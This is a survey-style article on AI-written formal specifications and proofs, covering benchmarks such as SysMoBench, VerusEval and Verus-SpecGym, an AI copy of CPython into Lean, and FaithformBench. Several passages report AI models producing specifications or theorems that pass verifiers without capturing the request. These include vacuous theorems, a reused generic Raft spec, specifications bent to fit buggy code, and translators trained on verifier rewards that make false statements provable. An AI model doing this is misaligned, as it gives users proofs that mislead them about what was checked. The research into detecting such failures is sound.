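Such a search can succeed even with an unreliable model. If the model suggests a bug, a developer can check whether it exists in the real code, so a mistake in the model only wastes some time. But if the AI proves that a model has no race conditions, the real program may still have one in a part that the model leaves out. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, say an AI could easily leave out an error-handling path or the possibility that a function calls back into code that has not yet finished.

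Even an expert has to make decisions before starting a proof. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several threads. The expert must choose which property to prove, such as that the queue never corrupts memory or that items leave in the order they arrived. They must also decide whether memory requests can fail in the model, and which operations other threads can't interrupt. If the AI assumes that removing an item is a single uninterruptible step when the real code takes two, it may prove that no item leaves the queue twice in the model, even though this can happen in the program.

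The *SysMoBench* benchmark tests how well language models write TLA+ descriptions of real systems. Tolmach and Klaus report that leading models scored near 100 per cent on syntax, meaning that TLA+ tools could read their descriptions, but only around 46 per cent on conformance to the actual code. One can check conformance by recording the steps that a running system takes and testing whether the description permits the same steps.

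One case in the benchmark is Etcd, a database that keeps copies of important settings on several computers, which use a protocol called Raft to agree on every change. When the SysMoBench team asked Claude for a specification of Etcd's version of Raft, it essentially returned the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but described little about how Etcd itself works.

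This failure is easy to overlook because the specification describes Raft correctly, and Etcd does use Raft. But experts have studied the published protocol for years, so a new bug is much more likely to lie where Etcd's programmers departed from it, for instance to make it faster. Claude's specification leaves out those departures. A proof about it would confirm again that Raft works, and would remain valid however Etcd's code changed. In the ZooKeeper example from the first section, the model at least attempted to describe the real program, though it got one data structure wrong.

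### Connecting a model to its program

Tolmach and Klaus would rather translate the code with a conventional program than with a language model. Such a translator has one rule for each construct of the programming language, such as addition, "if" and loops. Its developers can prove that each rule preserves the meaning of its construct. Since every program consists of these constructs, nested inside one another, it follows by induction that the translation of any program is correct. The C compiler CompCert has a proof of this kind. The method requires a formal definition of the programming language. Writing one is a large project, but the same definition can be used for every program in that language.

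An incorrect translation rule also causes the same error in every program that uses the construct it translates, so correcting the rule once fixes them all. A language model may translate one loop correctly and make a mistake in the next, and correcting one output doesn't fix the others.

Anthropic's work on compiled code takes this further because it needs hardly any translation. The theorems are about the compiled file itself, and the only model is of the processor and Linux. An error in that model could affect all 239 theorems, so it is worth checking very carefully.

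Differential fuzzing is a safeguard that takes less effort. It runs the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compares the results, so it works for any model that a computer can run. Agreement does not prove that the two are equivalent. If they differ on a fraction q of the inputs that the fuzzer might generate, the probability that n independent inputs reveal no difference is (1 − q)^n. With 50,000 inputs, that probability is less than 1 per cent if the difference affects one input in 10,000, but 95 per cent if it affects one in a million.

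For a deliberately simplified model, such as one of a network protocol, comparing outputs is not enough, because the model omits most of what the program does. Someone has to argue that every relevant behaviour of the program corresponds to one that the model permits. According to Tolmach and Klaus, AI-written formalisations tend to skip this step.

### Copying CPython function by function

Andrews and Zhang applied differential testing on a large scale. They had Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, and every function goes through four steps:

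1. An agent rewrites the function in Lean, following the original line by line, including its error messages.
2. The agent runs the copy and the real Python side by side on at least 50,000 inputs chosen to be difficult. Any disagreement means that the copy is wrong.
3. The agent states something that should always be true of the function, and proves it. If the statement turns out to be false, the agent proves that instead.
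4. A second agent, which did not do the work, compares it with the original and tries to break it. Only functions that survive this review count.

By November 2026, the project had 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and the reviewing agent had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of CPython. These cover all of the grammar rules and 35 per cent of the built-in types, but only 10 per cent of the core that executes programs.

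One of the smaller functions shows what copying line by line involves. In Python, range(lo, hi, step) stands for the numbers from lo up to but not including hi, in steps of the given size. CPython has a C function that counts them. When step is positive and lo is less than hi, it computes

count = 1 + ⌊(hi − 1 − lo) / step⌋

For range(0, 10, 3) this gives 1 + ⌊9/3⌋ = 4, and the numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9. But the computer stores lo and hi in a limited number of bits, usually 64, so they can range from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. If they are at opposite ends, hi − 1 − lo is 2^64 − 2, twice the largest value this type can hold. The C code avoids the problem by switching to unsigned arithmetic, which has no negative numbers and reaches 2^64 − 1.

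To write this in Lean, the agent defined addition and subtraction that wrap around as they do in C. Lean's ordinary whole numbers would have been easier to use, but they have no limit, so the copy would return the right count even if the C code overflowed, and a proof about it would hide the bug. CPython also has a slower function for very large numbers, and code that chooses between the two functions. The agent proved that all three always give the same, correct count.

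### Theorems that a broken function would pass

In their first attempt, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one theorem about each. The agents did so, and every proof was valid, but many of the theorems established nothing useful. Fewer than half of the functions examined in a separate review passed it, and in one file only 21 per cent did.

An example is the theorem "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero". This is true of the function that counts the items in a range, but it is also true of a function that always crashes, because it never returns a number. The theorem has the same loophole as the Hoare triple, which doesn't cover runs that do not finish. The theorem would also hold for a version that returns 0 for very large ranges or is off by one when it counts down.

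The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem. The theorem "It always returns the right count" rules out all three broken versions. This check had a large effect on acceptance. Of the 142 functions in typeobject.c, the reviewer accepted none in the first round, two in the second, 41 in the third, 130 in the fourth and 135 in the fifth. The number of accepted functions sometimes falls, because when the reviewer finds that an accepted theorem is wrong about real Python, the project withdraws everything that depended on it. For enum.py, the number dropped from 35 of 39 functions to 29 before reaching 37 in the ninth round.

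The reviewer is still an AI, so it may overlook what the first agent overlooked. The comparison with real Python is a more independent check. Andrews and Zhang also apply it to the theorems, running every accepted statement against CPython. This caught several theorems that had valid proofs but were false of the real program. In one case, involving a 16-terabyte string, the Lean copy of CPython's fast JSON encoder assumed that every request for memory succeeds, but on a real computer such requests can fail, as lean-zip's archive parser also showed.

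The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. They tend to occur in situations that programmers seldom think about, such as when an object changes a dictionary during a lookup of that object. The agent comes across these situations because it has to decide what should happen in every case to write a theorem that covers them all.

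A crash is plainly a bug, but other reports are harder to judge, because if Python is defined as whatever CPython does, CPython cannot be wrong. The copy reproduces the program's behaviour, mistakes included, so a bug appears only when that behaviour conflicts with a statement that the agent thought should be true. The agent bases these statements on names, comments, documentation and general knowledge, none of which establishes whether the behaviour is a bug. Python's developers have to decide whether each reported behaviour is a mistake or part of the language.

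### Bugs that do not crash anything

An earlier Anthropic project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, ran into the same problem without using proofs. Its agent reads existing Python code, infers properties the code should have, and tests them on many generated inputs. One property was that numpy.random.wald, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, never returns a negative number. It sometimes did, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

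The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. The team reviewed 50 of them by hand and found that 56 per cent described valid bugs. After an AI had ranked all the reports, 86 per cent of the top-scoring ones were valid. One invalid report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent noticed that the result was not always a Sunday, which seems a reasonable requirement. But the function can also use the older Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intentional. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide the correct property to test.

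Mistakes such as the negative random numbers are called logic bugs. The program runs normally but breaks a rule, often one that nobody has written down. The 239 no-crash theorems would not rule out most of these bugs, because a wrong answer causes a crash only if an assertion checks it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published on 2 December 2026, compares four ways of using language models to find them. An oracle is an automatic signal that something has gone wrong, such as a crash. The researchers tested each method on known bugs and in a search for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. A team that mainly wants to find logic bugs may therefore not need elaborate machinery. But a search that finds no bugs does not prove that there are none, and such a proof still requires someone to write down the rule.

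## How often AI-written specifications match the request

In many of the projects described so far, an AI model wrote the specification, so the proofs are useful only if that specification matches the request. In 2026, several teams measured how often models write a matching specification, and their results ranged from a quarter to more than four fifths of cases. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted as a match.

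### Four ways to measure faithfulness

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search function as an example to explain the problem. The function receives a sorted array and a number k, and must return the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, it must return 1.

The simplest method is to try the specification on sample inputs and outputs. For this array and k = 20, it should accept the answer 1 and reject 3, because the 20 at position 3 is not the leftmost. The precondition should exclude invalid inputs, such as the unsorted array 3, 2, 3. Such tests can show that a specification is wrong without an expert-written version for comparison, but they miss mistakes that affect only untested inputs.

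Researchers can also compare the specification with a trusted reference. If a verifier proves the two equivalent, they agree on every input. But the reference itself may be wrong, as 80 of the 161 human-written references in CLEVER arguably were. A failed proof also does not necessarily mean the two differ, because the solver may only have lacked a hint.

Another option is to give the verifier a deliberately wrong program, such as a search function that returns any position of k. If the verifier accepts it, the specification is too weak. This method misses specifications that are too strong, because those reject wrong programs as well as correct ones. It also exposes only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to put into a program.

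Finally, a person or an AI model can read the request and the specification and judge whether they match. This takes the least preparation, but judges overlook many mismatches. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge specifications it had written. Of the 191 that failed at least one concrete test, it marked 49, about a quarter, as correct. A different model might judge them better.

People also find these judgements difficult. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had at least two team members independently compare each AI-written specification with the original. Their agreement was 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They disagreed more than 275 times on specifications generated from plain-language descriptions, because the descriptions were ambiguous.

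Sometimes the supplied text is not enough to judge whether a statement is faithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a benchmark for testing judges, which four experts annotated over about eight person-months. In some of its items, a statement is faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, and the text does not settle which reading is right. A good judge should answer that the material is insufficient.

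### Two meanings of "sound"

The most careful definitions come from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, an October study of specifications for Rust programs. They compare an AI-written precondition P and postcondition Q with a reference, P₀ and Q₀, by asking Verus to prove four implications:

- P₀ → P: the AI's specification covers every input that the reference covers.
- Q → Q₀: it accepts only outputs that the reference accepts.
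- P → P₀: it covers no inputs beyond those of the reference.
- Q₀ → Q: it accepts every output that the reference accepts.

They call the specification sound if P₀ → P and Q → Q₀ both hold, so it is at least as strong as the reference. They call it complete if P → P₀ and Q₀ → Q both hold, so it is no stronger than the reference. If all four implications hold, the specification and the reference are equivalent.

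A more demanding postcondition strengthens a specification, but a more demanding precondition weakens it, because the program may do anything on inputs that the precondition excludes.

Other papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition sound if it lets in no invalid inputs (P → P₀), a condition that Wang, Jiang and colleagues include in completeness. The two papers use the terms the same way for postconditions. The table shows how each paper's definitions would classify four faulty specifications of the search function.

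| Mistake | Effect | Wang, Jiang and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | Too weak: it guarantees nothing for arrays with repeated numbers | Not sound | Not complete |
| The precondition allows unsorted arrays | Too strong: a correct search that relies on sorting fails | Not complete | Not sound |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Too strong: no answer is acceptable when k is absent | Not complete | Not complete |
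| The postcondition allows any position of k | Too weak: it accepts position 3 in the example | Not sound | Not sound |

A reader who compares "soundness" scores from different papers may therefore be comparing opposite mistakes.

### Accepted by Verus but different from the reference

VerusEval tested four systems that generate Verus specifications and proofs, using five models in all, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder. These models are older than those in the other Verus study. Each of the 762 tasks, 450 of which come from the vericoding benchmark, had a reference program and a reference specification. The systems produced 13,716 files, and Verus accepted 7,134 of them. The study excluded 53 that contained no runnable version of the required function.

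The remaining 7,081 files would all count as successes if verification were the only test. The team ran three further checks. The first detected vacuous specifications, whose precondition is never true or whose postcondition is always true. The second tested the specification on sample inputs and outputs, and the third compared it with the reference. Only 42.3 per cent of the files passed all three.

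In a typical failure, the AI specified a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. Its postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the postcondition. Verus accepted the file because the actual program returned a shortest list from the collection, which also satisfied this weaker requirement.

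Some of the other 57.7 per cent may also have been correct. About 24 per cent of the accepted files had a concrete defect, such as a sample input on which the specification was wrong. For another 29 per cent, the only evidence of a mismatch was that Verus had failed to prove one of the four implications. Most of the rest had unfinished checks. If the references are correct, the true share of matching specifications is therefore between 42 and 76 per cent.

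Some reference specifications were incorrect. One, for finding the smallest number in an array, omitted the requirement that the result occur in the array. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from a translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted AI-written specifications for this task, from five models, included the requirement, and all 11 counted as different from the reference. After the team repaired the reference, 10 of them matched it.

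Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references, partly by looking for tasks where several models had written stronger specifications than the reference. Reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them. The rate among all 762 references is probably much lower, since the team did not choose these 61 at random.

The verifier's acceptance rate was also a poor guide to which model wrote specifications that better captured the request. Within one of the four systems, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for files from DeepSeek-Reasoner than for files from Llama, but there was no clear difference in how often the two models' specifications matched the reference.

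### What sample tests overlook

Of the accepted files that passed every available sample test, Verus proved only 63.2 per cent equivalent to the reference. To find out what the tests missed, the team took specifications known to match and made one small change to each, such as deleting a condition or replacing n ≥ 0 with n > 0. They kept 943 altered versions that Verus still accepted, and the tests detected 771 of them.

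Some changes went undetected because the tests were badly chosen. One precondition required N to be greater than 0 and an array to have length N. After the team deleted N > 0, the specification wrongly allowed N = 0. But every invalid input in the tests also had an array of the wrong length, so the specification still rejected all of them. Better tests would include inputs that break one condition at a time.

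The tests detected none of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stronger. Their examples of correct outputs came from running the reference program, and if that program meets the stronger postcondition, none of its outputs can violate it. For example, several lists in a collection might tie for shortest, and the reference program might return the first. A postcondition that requires the first would pass every such test, but it would reject a correct program that returns the last. To detect this, the tests need several correct outputs for the same input.

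### Specifications from contest problems

Verus-SpecGym more closely resembles the situation of someone who has only a request. Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and asked AI agents to turn each English problem statement into a precondition and a postcondition. The agents could run Verus and read its documentation. They had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 for each problem, and saw three sample tests.

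To succeed, a specification had to pass every test in a larger hidden set, which averaged more than 200 tests per problem. Many of these tests came from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants write to break one another's solutions. If Codeforces had rejected a hack as invalid, the specification's precondition had to reject it too. If the hack was valid and made a solution fail, the postcondition had to reject the solution's wrong output. Verus specifications are logical formulas rather than ordinary code, so to run them on the tests, the team extended a Verus feature that compiles them into Rust functions.

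Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, largely because many of their specifications did not compile.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent if the tests had contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. Almost a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted everything they should have, but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output. A user who tried a specification on a few normal examples would not notice this error.

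Some specifications failed because they left out an assumption about the input that the problem statement guaranteed, which can make it impossible to prove that a correct program is correct. Others accepted wrong answers. For example, one allowed pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one. One of Gemini's specifications rejected right answers because it included a needlessly complicated condition about intervals, while Claude's passed with a simpler condition.

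Misunderstanding the problem explains only part of this. The team looked at 187 problems where each input had a single right answer and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. For those 153, it could work out the answer but failed to state in Verus what makes an answer right. Models have had far more training in writing programs than in writing specifications.

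Contest problems are also unusually precise about the permitted inputs and the required output. An office worker's request for a program will usually specify less, so the same models would probably do worse on it. Newer models with larger budgets may do better, however.

### When the program misleads the model

In the VerusEval example with the shortest list, the program was correct, but the specification was too weak. It is worse when the program is wrong and the model uses it as evidence of what the user wanted. Forge can make this error because it derives its specifications from the generated Java.

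In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often something similar happens when the model also has the original request. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave a model the problem statement and one program, without saying whether the program was correct, and the model wrote a specification in ACSL, a language for annotating C. The verifier Frama-C then checked whether the program met the specification.

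A faithful specification makes verification fail if the program is wrong. But verification can also fail because the specification is wrong or too hard to prove, so the team ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see which outputs it accepted. The table gives the results for the 903 wrong programs.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the requirement, program fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
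| Contradicts the requirement, program fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Follows the program's mistake, program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the mistake, program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

For each model, only 24 to 26 per cent of the wrong programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. Frama-C accepted a wrong program in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7 per cent. In 111 of these cases the specification copied the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak.

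GPT-5.5's figure of 26 per cent may be too low. Of its specifications, 303 were too complex for the tests, and some of those may have been faithful. The classification is approximate, since it agreed only moderately with human judgements on a sample of 150. The team had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In Yao's experiments with Lean, GPT-5.4 did far better once it could reason and use tools, which suggests that such settings matter a great deal.

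Copying the code into the specification can make the proof easier, as one of the correct programs shows. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure. The first figure is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous figure, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program computes the count for the nth figure as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given both the requirement and the program, it wrote the step-by-step definition into the specification, and Frama-C's solvers could not prove that the formula matches that definition. When it was given only the program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately.

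The copied specification only repeats the formula that the program returns, 2n(n − 1) + 1, so any error in the formula would also appear in the specification. Yet in a table of verification rates, this counts as a success and the more faithful attempt counts as a failure. Across the three models and 500 correct programs, Frama-C verified 22.7 per cent of attempts when the model was given only the code, and 18.5 per cent when it was also given the requirement.

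Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried to keep the two sources apart by having the model first derive a precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone. The model then saw the program and revised its specification in response to Frama-C's output and an AI judge. For wrong programs, the success rate across all three models rose from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent. However, GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer matching specifications with the revisions than without them. A failed verification shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which is wrong. The model can end the disagreement by changing the specification to fit the program.

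The team compared its method with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in ordinary language about whether a program meets its requirement. HoarePrompt scored 0.79 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and the best version of the formal method scored 0.27. The scoring put the formal method at a disadvantage, because it got credit for rejecting a wrong program only if its specification also matched the requirement. But the formal method also rejected most of the correct programs, so someone who only wants a quick opinion on a program would currently do better to ask a model directly.

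### Specifications for programs that use pointers

The VeriFast study reports the highest match rate. VeriFast verifies programs that manipulate memory directly, and its proofs must track which memory each function may use. Fan and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o 303 C functions, each in three versions. The first version described the function's behaviour in plain-language comments, the second gave a formal precondition and postcondition, and the third added further details that the proof needs.

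When the models started from plain language, 83 per cent of their preconditions and postconditions had the same meaning as the original or were stronger. With either formal version, the figure was 97 per cent. A model given a formal version mostly has to copy what is already there, so the 14-percentage-point gap roughly indicates how much is lost in translation from English. Of the 116 specifications that became weaker, 114 came from the plain-language version.

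This 83 per cent is less impressive than it looks, partly because the comments described the state of memory in almost mathematical terms, which few users would do. The original specifications could also be weak. One function adds a new value to the end of a linked list, but its comment and formal postcondition require only that the result be a list without loops. A function that returned the old list without adding anything would satisfy both. Even a perfect translation of this comment would therefore omit the requirement that the function add the value.

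The models also had far more trouble with the proofs than with the translation. VeriFast accepted only 24.6 per cent of the functions that started from plain language. In more than half of the cases, then, a model wrote an acceptable precondition and postcondition but no working proof. In VerusEval, the proofs succeeded but the specifications were often wrong, a difference that a single success rate would not show.

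### Errors that disappear in translation

Mathematicians face the same problem when an AI translates their statements into Lean. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured it without human-written translations. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. An AI system then translated both versions into Lean, and a second system tried to prove or disprove the translations. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the translation can be proved, the translator has silently corrected the error.

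The false claim that 3^(x+2) = 51 if 3^x = 5 comes from this benchmark. The original step had the correct value, 45, which is 5 × 9. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, turned the altered step into

∀ x ∈ ℕ: 3^x = 5 → 3^(x+2) = 51

where ℕ stands for the natural numbers. No natural number meets the condition, so Lean accepts a proof. If x may be any real number, x ≈ 1.465 meets the condition, 3^(x+2) is 45, and the statement is false. Kimina had used real numbers when it translated the correct version.

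A program specification with the same fault would be vacuous. The person who asked for the program would see a successful proof, with no sign that the original request contained a mistake.

All four specialised translation models that Cornish and colleagues tested often corrected errors in this way. Goedel handled correct steps best, but it was also the most likely to make false steps provable on the three harder sets of problems. Both results are probably due to its training, which rewards formal statements that have proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made such corrections much less often. A model trained mainly to write specifications that pass a verifier could learn to make the same corrections as Goedel, although Cornish and colleagues did not test this.

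Their method finds only some unfaithful translations. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, even though its output has nothing to do with the input.

Errors of this kind can also affect large projects. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon objected. One, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements had been formalised, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) quote his comments in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* as evidence that AI models are bad at both translating and judging translations.

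### A correct theorem with a different proof

The main example in that paper is OpenAI's proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean theorem is correct, but dispute that it confirms the written proof, because the two do not always match.

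In one lemma, the written proof bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest lemma in Lean needs m + 5, so it proves slightly less. The Lean proof sums a different series at this point and still reaches the final theorem. It would not reveal a mistake in the written lemma.

This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the written argument, but much less for programs, which usually have no written proof. A model may use any loop invariants and lemmas, as long as the verifier accepts them and the final specification is faithful.

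### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much broader claim that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem. If this applied to ordinary program specifications, no improvement in AI could make automatic translation fully reliable.

Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation

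p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is true of every number, but r may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no n fits the definition. Lean can still accept a translation because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. This makes r equal to 1, which does not follow from the textbook's definition.

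Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to translate the remark if r exists and to refuse if it does not. The translator must therefore determine whether there is an n for which no x₁ to x_k solve the equation. Even determining whether a single equation has a solution is, in general, as hard as determining whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. The question about n is harder still, because with nine or more unknowns x, even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always answer it.

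They then make the definition of n more complicated by adding alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and rank the resulting problems by how many limits they need. A problem needs one limit if an algorithm can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody may know when it has settled. The halting problem needs one, because an algorithm can answer "never stops" and change its answer if the program stops. The question about n needs two limits, and each further layer adds another. Since there is no largest number of layers, no fixed number of limits is enough for a translator that has to handle them all. "Harder than any computational problem" here means harder than any problem that a fixed number of limits can solve.

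The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that the translator can handle every text of this kind, however contrived. The second is that it always either translates faithfully or declares that no faithful translation exists, so it never answers "I don't know". The third is that a text that refers to something nonexistent has no faithful translation.

The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. A translator could write: "There is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and if r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1." This makes the textbook's hidden assumption explicit. If no such n exists, the statement is false, but the translator can write it without knowing that, and deciding whether a claim is true can be far harder than translating it. Whoever tries to prove the statement will have to show that n exists.

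Short program specifications also seldom refer to things whose existence is hard to establish. For example, every finite list of numbers has a sorted rearrangement. One exception is a CLEVER task that depended on the Collatz conjecture. But many programs accept only inputs of limited size, such as arrays of at most 200,000 numbers. If everything in a specification has such a limit, the theorem does not apply, because a computer could in principle settle any question about the specification by trying every case, even if that would take too long in practice.

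A simpler version of the textbook problem occurs in ordinary requests. Someone who asks for the largest number in a list may not have thought about empty lists. If a model specifies a default value such as 0 for that case, the proof will succeed even though the program reports a number that was never in the list. It is easy to check whether a list is empty, but harder to notice that the request does not cover this case and to find out what the person wants.

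Detecting any of the mistakes in the Verus and C studies did not require an impossible computation. A test case was enough to show that a specification allowed the wrong position of k, and a careful reader could see that [9] was not in the collection. Even unlimited computing power would not show which meaning of "remove duplicates" a user had in mind.

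## Helping people check a specification: examples and translation back into English

Only the person who asked for a program knows what they meant, but most people cannot read formal logic, and those who can still make many mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 adults formal rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them. They chose correctly 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They tended to approve the rules, and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods did better on average but tended to be overconfident.

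The researchers also showed some of the rules in English, with words in place of the symbols. This did not significantly change accuracy, so spelling out a formula in words may not be enough. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a similar weakness among programmers who review conditions written by an AI.

A tool can instead ask the user what should happen for a particular input, or have a model describe in plain English what the specification guarantees and compare that description with the request.

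### Asking about a single input

The two readings of "remove duplicates" give different results for the list [3, 1, 3]. Keeping one copy of each number gives [3, 1], while dropping every repeated number gives [1]. The user can show which reading they mean by answering "Should [3, 1, 3] become [3, 1]?", which takes no knowledge of formal logic. Asking about [3, 1] wouldn't help, because both readings leave that list unchanged.

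Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that finds such questions automatically:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs for the request, and many tests that each pair an input with an output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
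4. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the input should never occur.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with a right-or-wrong answer and chooses the next test.

The score for a test t is

score(t) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

where the two counts are the numbers of candidates that pass and fail it. Suppose a model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". On [3, 1, 3], six return [3, 1], three return [1], and one, which keeps the last copy of each number, returns [1, 3]. The test "[3, 1, 3] becomes [3, 1]" passes on six and fails on four, so it scores about 0.67. The test "[3, 1] becomes [3, 1]" passes on all ten and scores 0. If the user rejects the output [3, 1], four candidates remain, and asking whether the result should be [1] separates those. If every question halved the candidates, seven would be enough to get from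 100 to one.

Lahiri's evidence that this helps people is a small 2024 user study of TiCoder. Lahiri describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of them as academics. Each did three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. For each task, they had to pick the correct program from five suggestions, four of which were faulty programs from GPT-3.5. Without TiCoder, participants succeeded 40 per cent of the time. When they first answered two yes-or-no questions from TiCoder, which removed one or two of the programs, they succeeded 84 per cent of the time and reported less mental effort.

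Having fewer programs to choose from explains only part of this gain, since it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20 per cent to between 25 and 33 per cent. Still, each result comes from only 15 judgements about very short programs.

In a third version, participants had to supply the output themselves, and their success rate was 64 per cent, not significantly better than without TiCoder. One question was about the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. When someone gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

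To test more tasks, the team replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. On 427 basic Python problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67 per cent of the time before any questions, 82 per cent after one yes-or-no question, and 84 per cent after five. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes.

### Ambiguities that nobody asks about

If all ten candidates keep one copy of each number, no test can reveal that the user wanted something else. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) criticizes a similar system, ClarifyGPT, for the same problem, since it asks the user nothing when its sampled programs agree. The candidates may well agree because they all come from the same model. Lahiri adds that writing many complete candidates becomes expensive for large programs.

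*Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tests an agent that lists the choices a request leaves open, such as which inputs are allowed and what order the results should have. The agent then asks up to three or up to ten questions before a model writes the Lean specification. This method doesn't depend on programs that disagree, but the agent can only ask about choices it notices.

A system can also ask the user to choose between interpretations. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), a user named Alice provides a photograph in which every face except hers is blurred. She wants a program that does this to all her photographs, but a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling might give the same result on this one. The system, Socrates, describes an imaginary picture on which the candidate programs would differ and offers a choice of answers, each matching a different interpretation. For these two programs,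 the picture could be one in which Alice isn't smiling.

### From examples to conditions

Each answer settles what should happen for one input, whereas a postcondition covers every input. Lahiri's research programme, intent formalisation, treats both as specifications that differ in coverage and in the effort they take. Approved examples take the least effort, followed by conditions that a program checks while it runs, logical specifications for a verifier such as Dafny, and small languages like 3D, from which a tool can generate the whole program. A team could ask about a few likely misunderstandings and write fuller specifications only where mistakes would be serious.

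In an early experiment, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could write useful postconditions from a program's comments, and reported the results in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They used 525 old bugs from Java projects, each with both its faulty and its corrected code. GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, wrote postconditions for the affected functions. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if the corrected code passed it on every test and the faulty code failed it on at least one. Together, the two models' postconditions caught 64 of the bugs, or 12 per cent.

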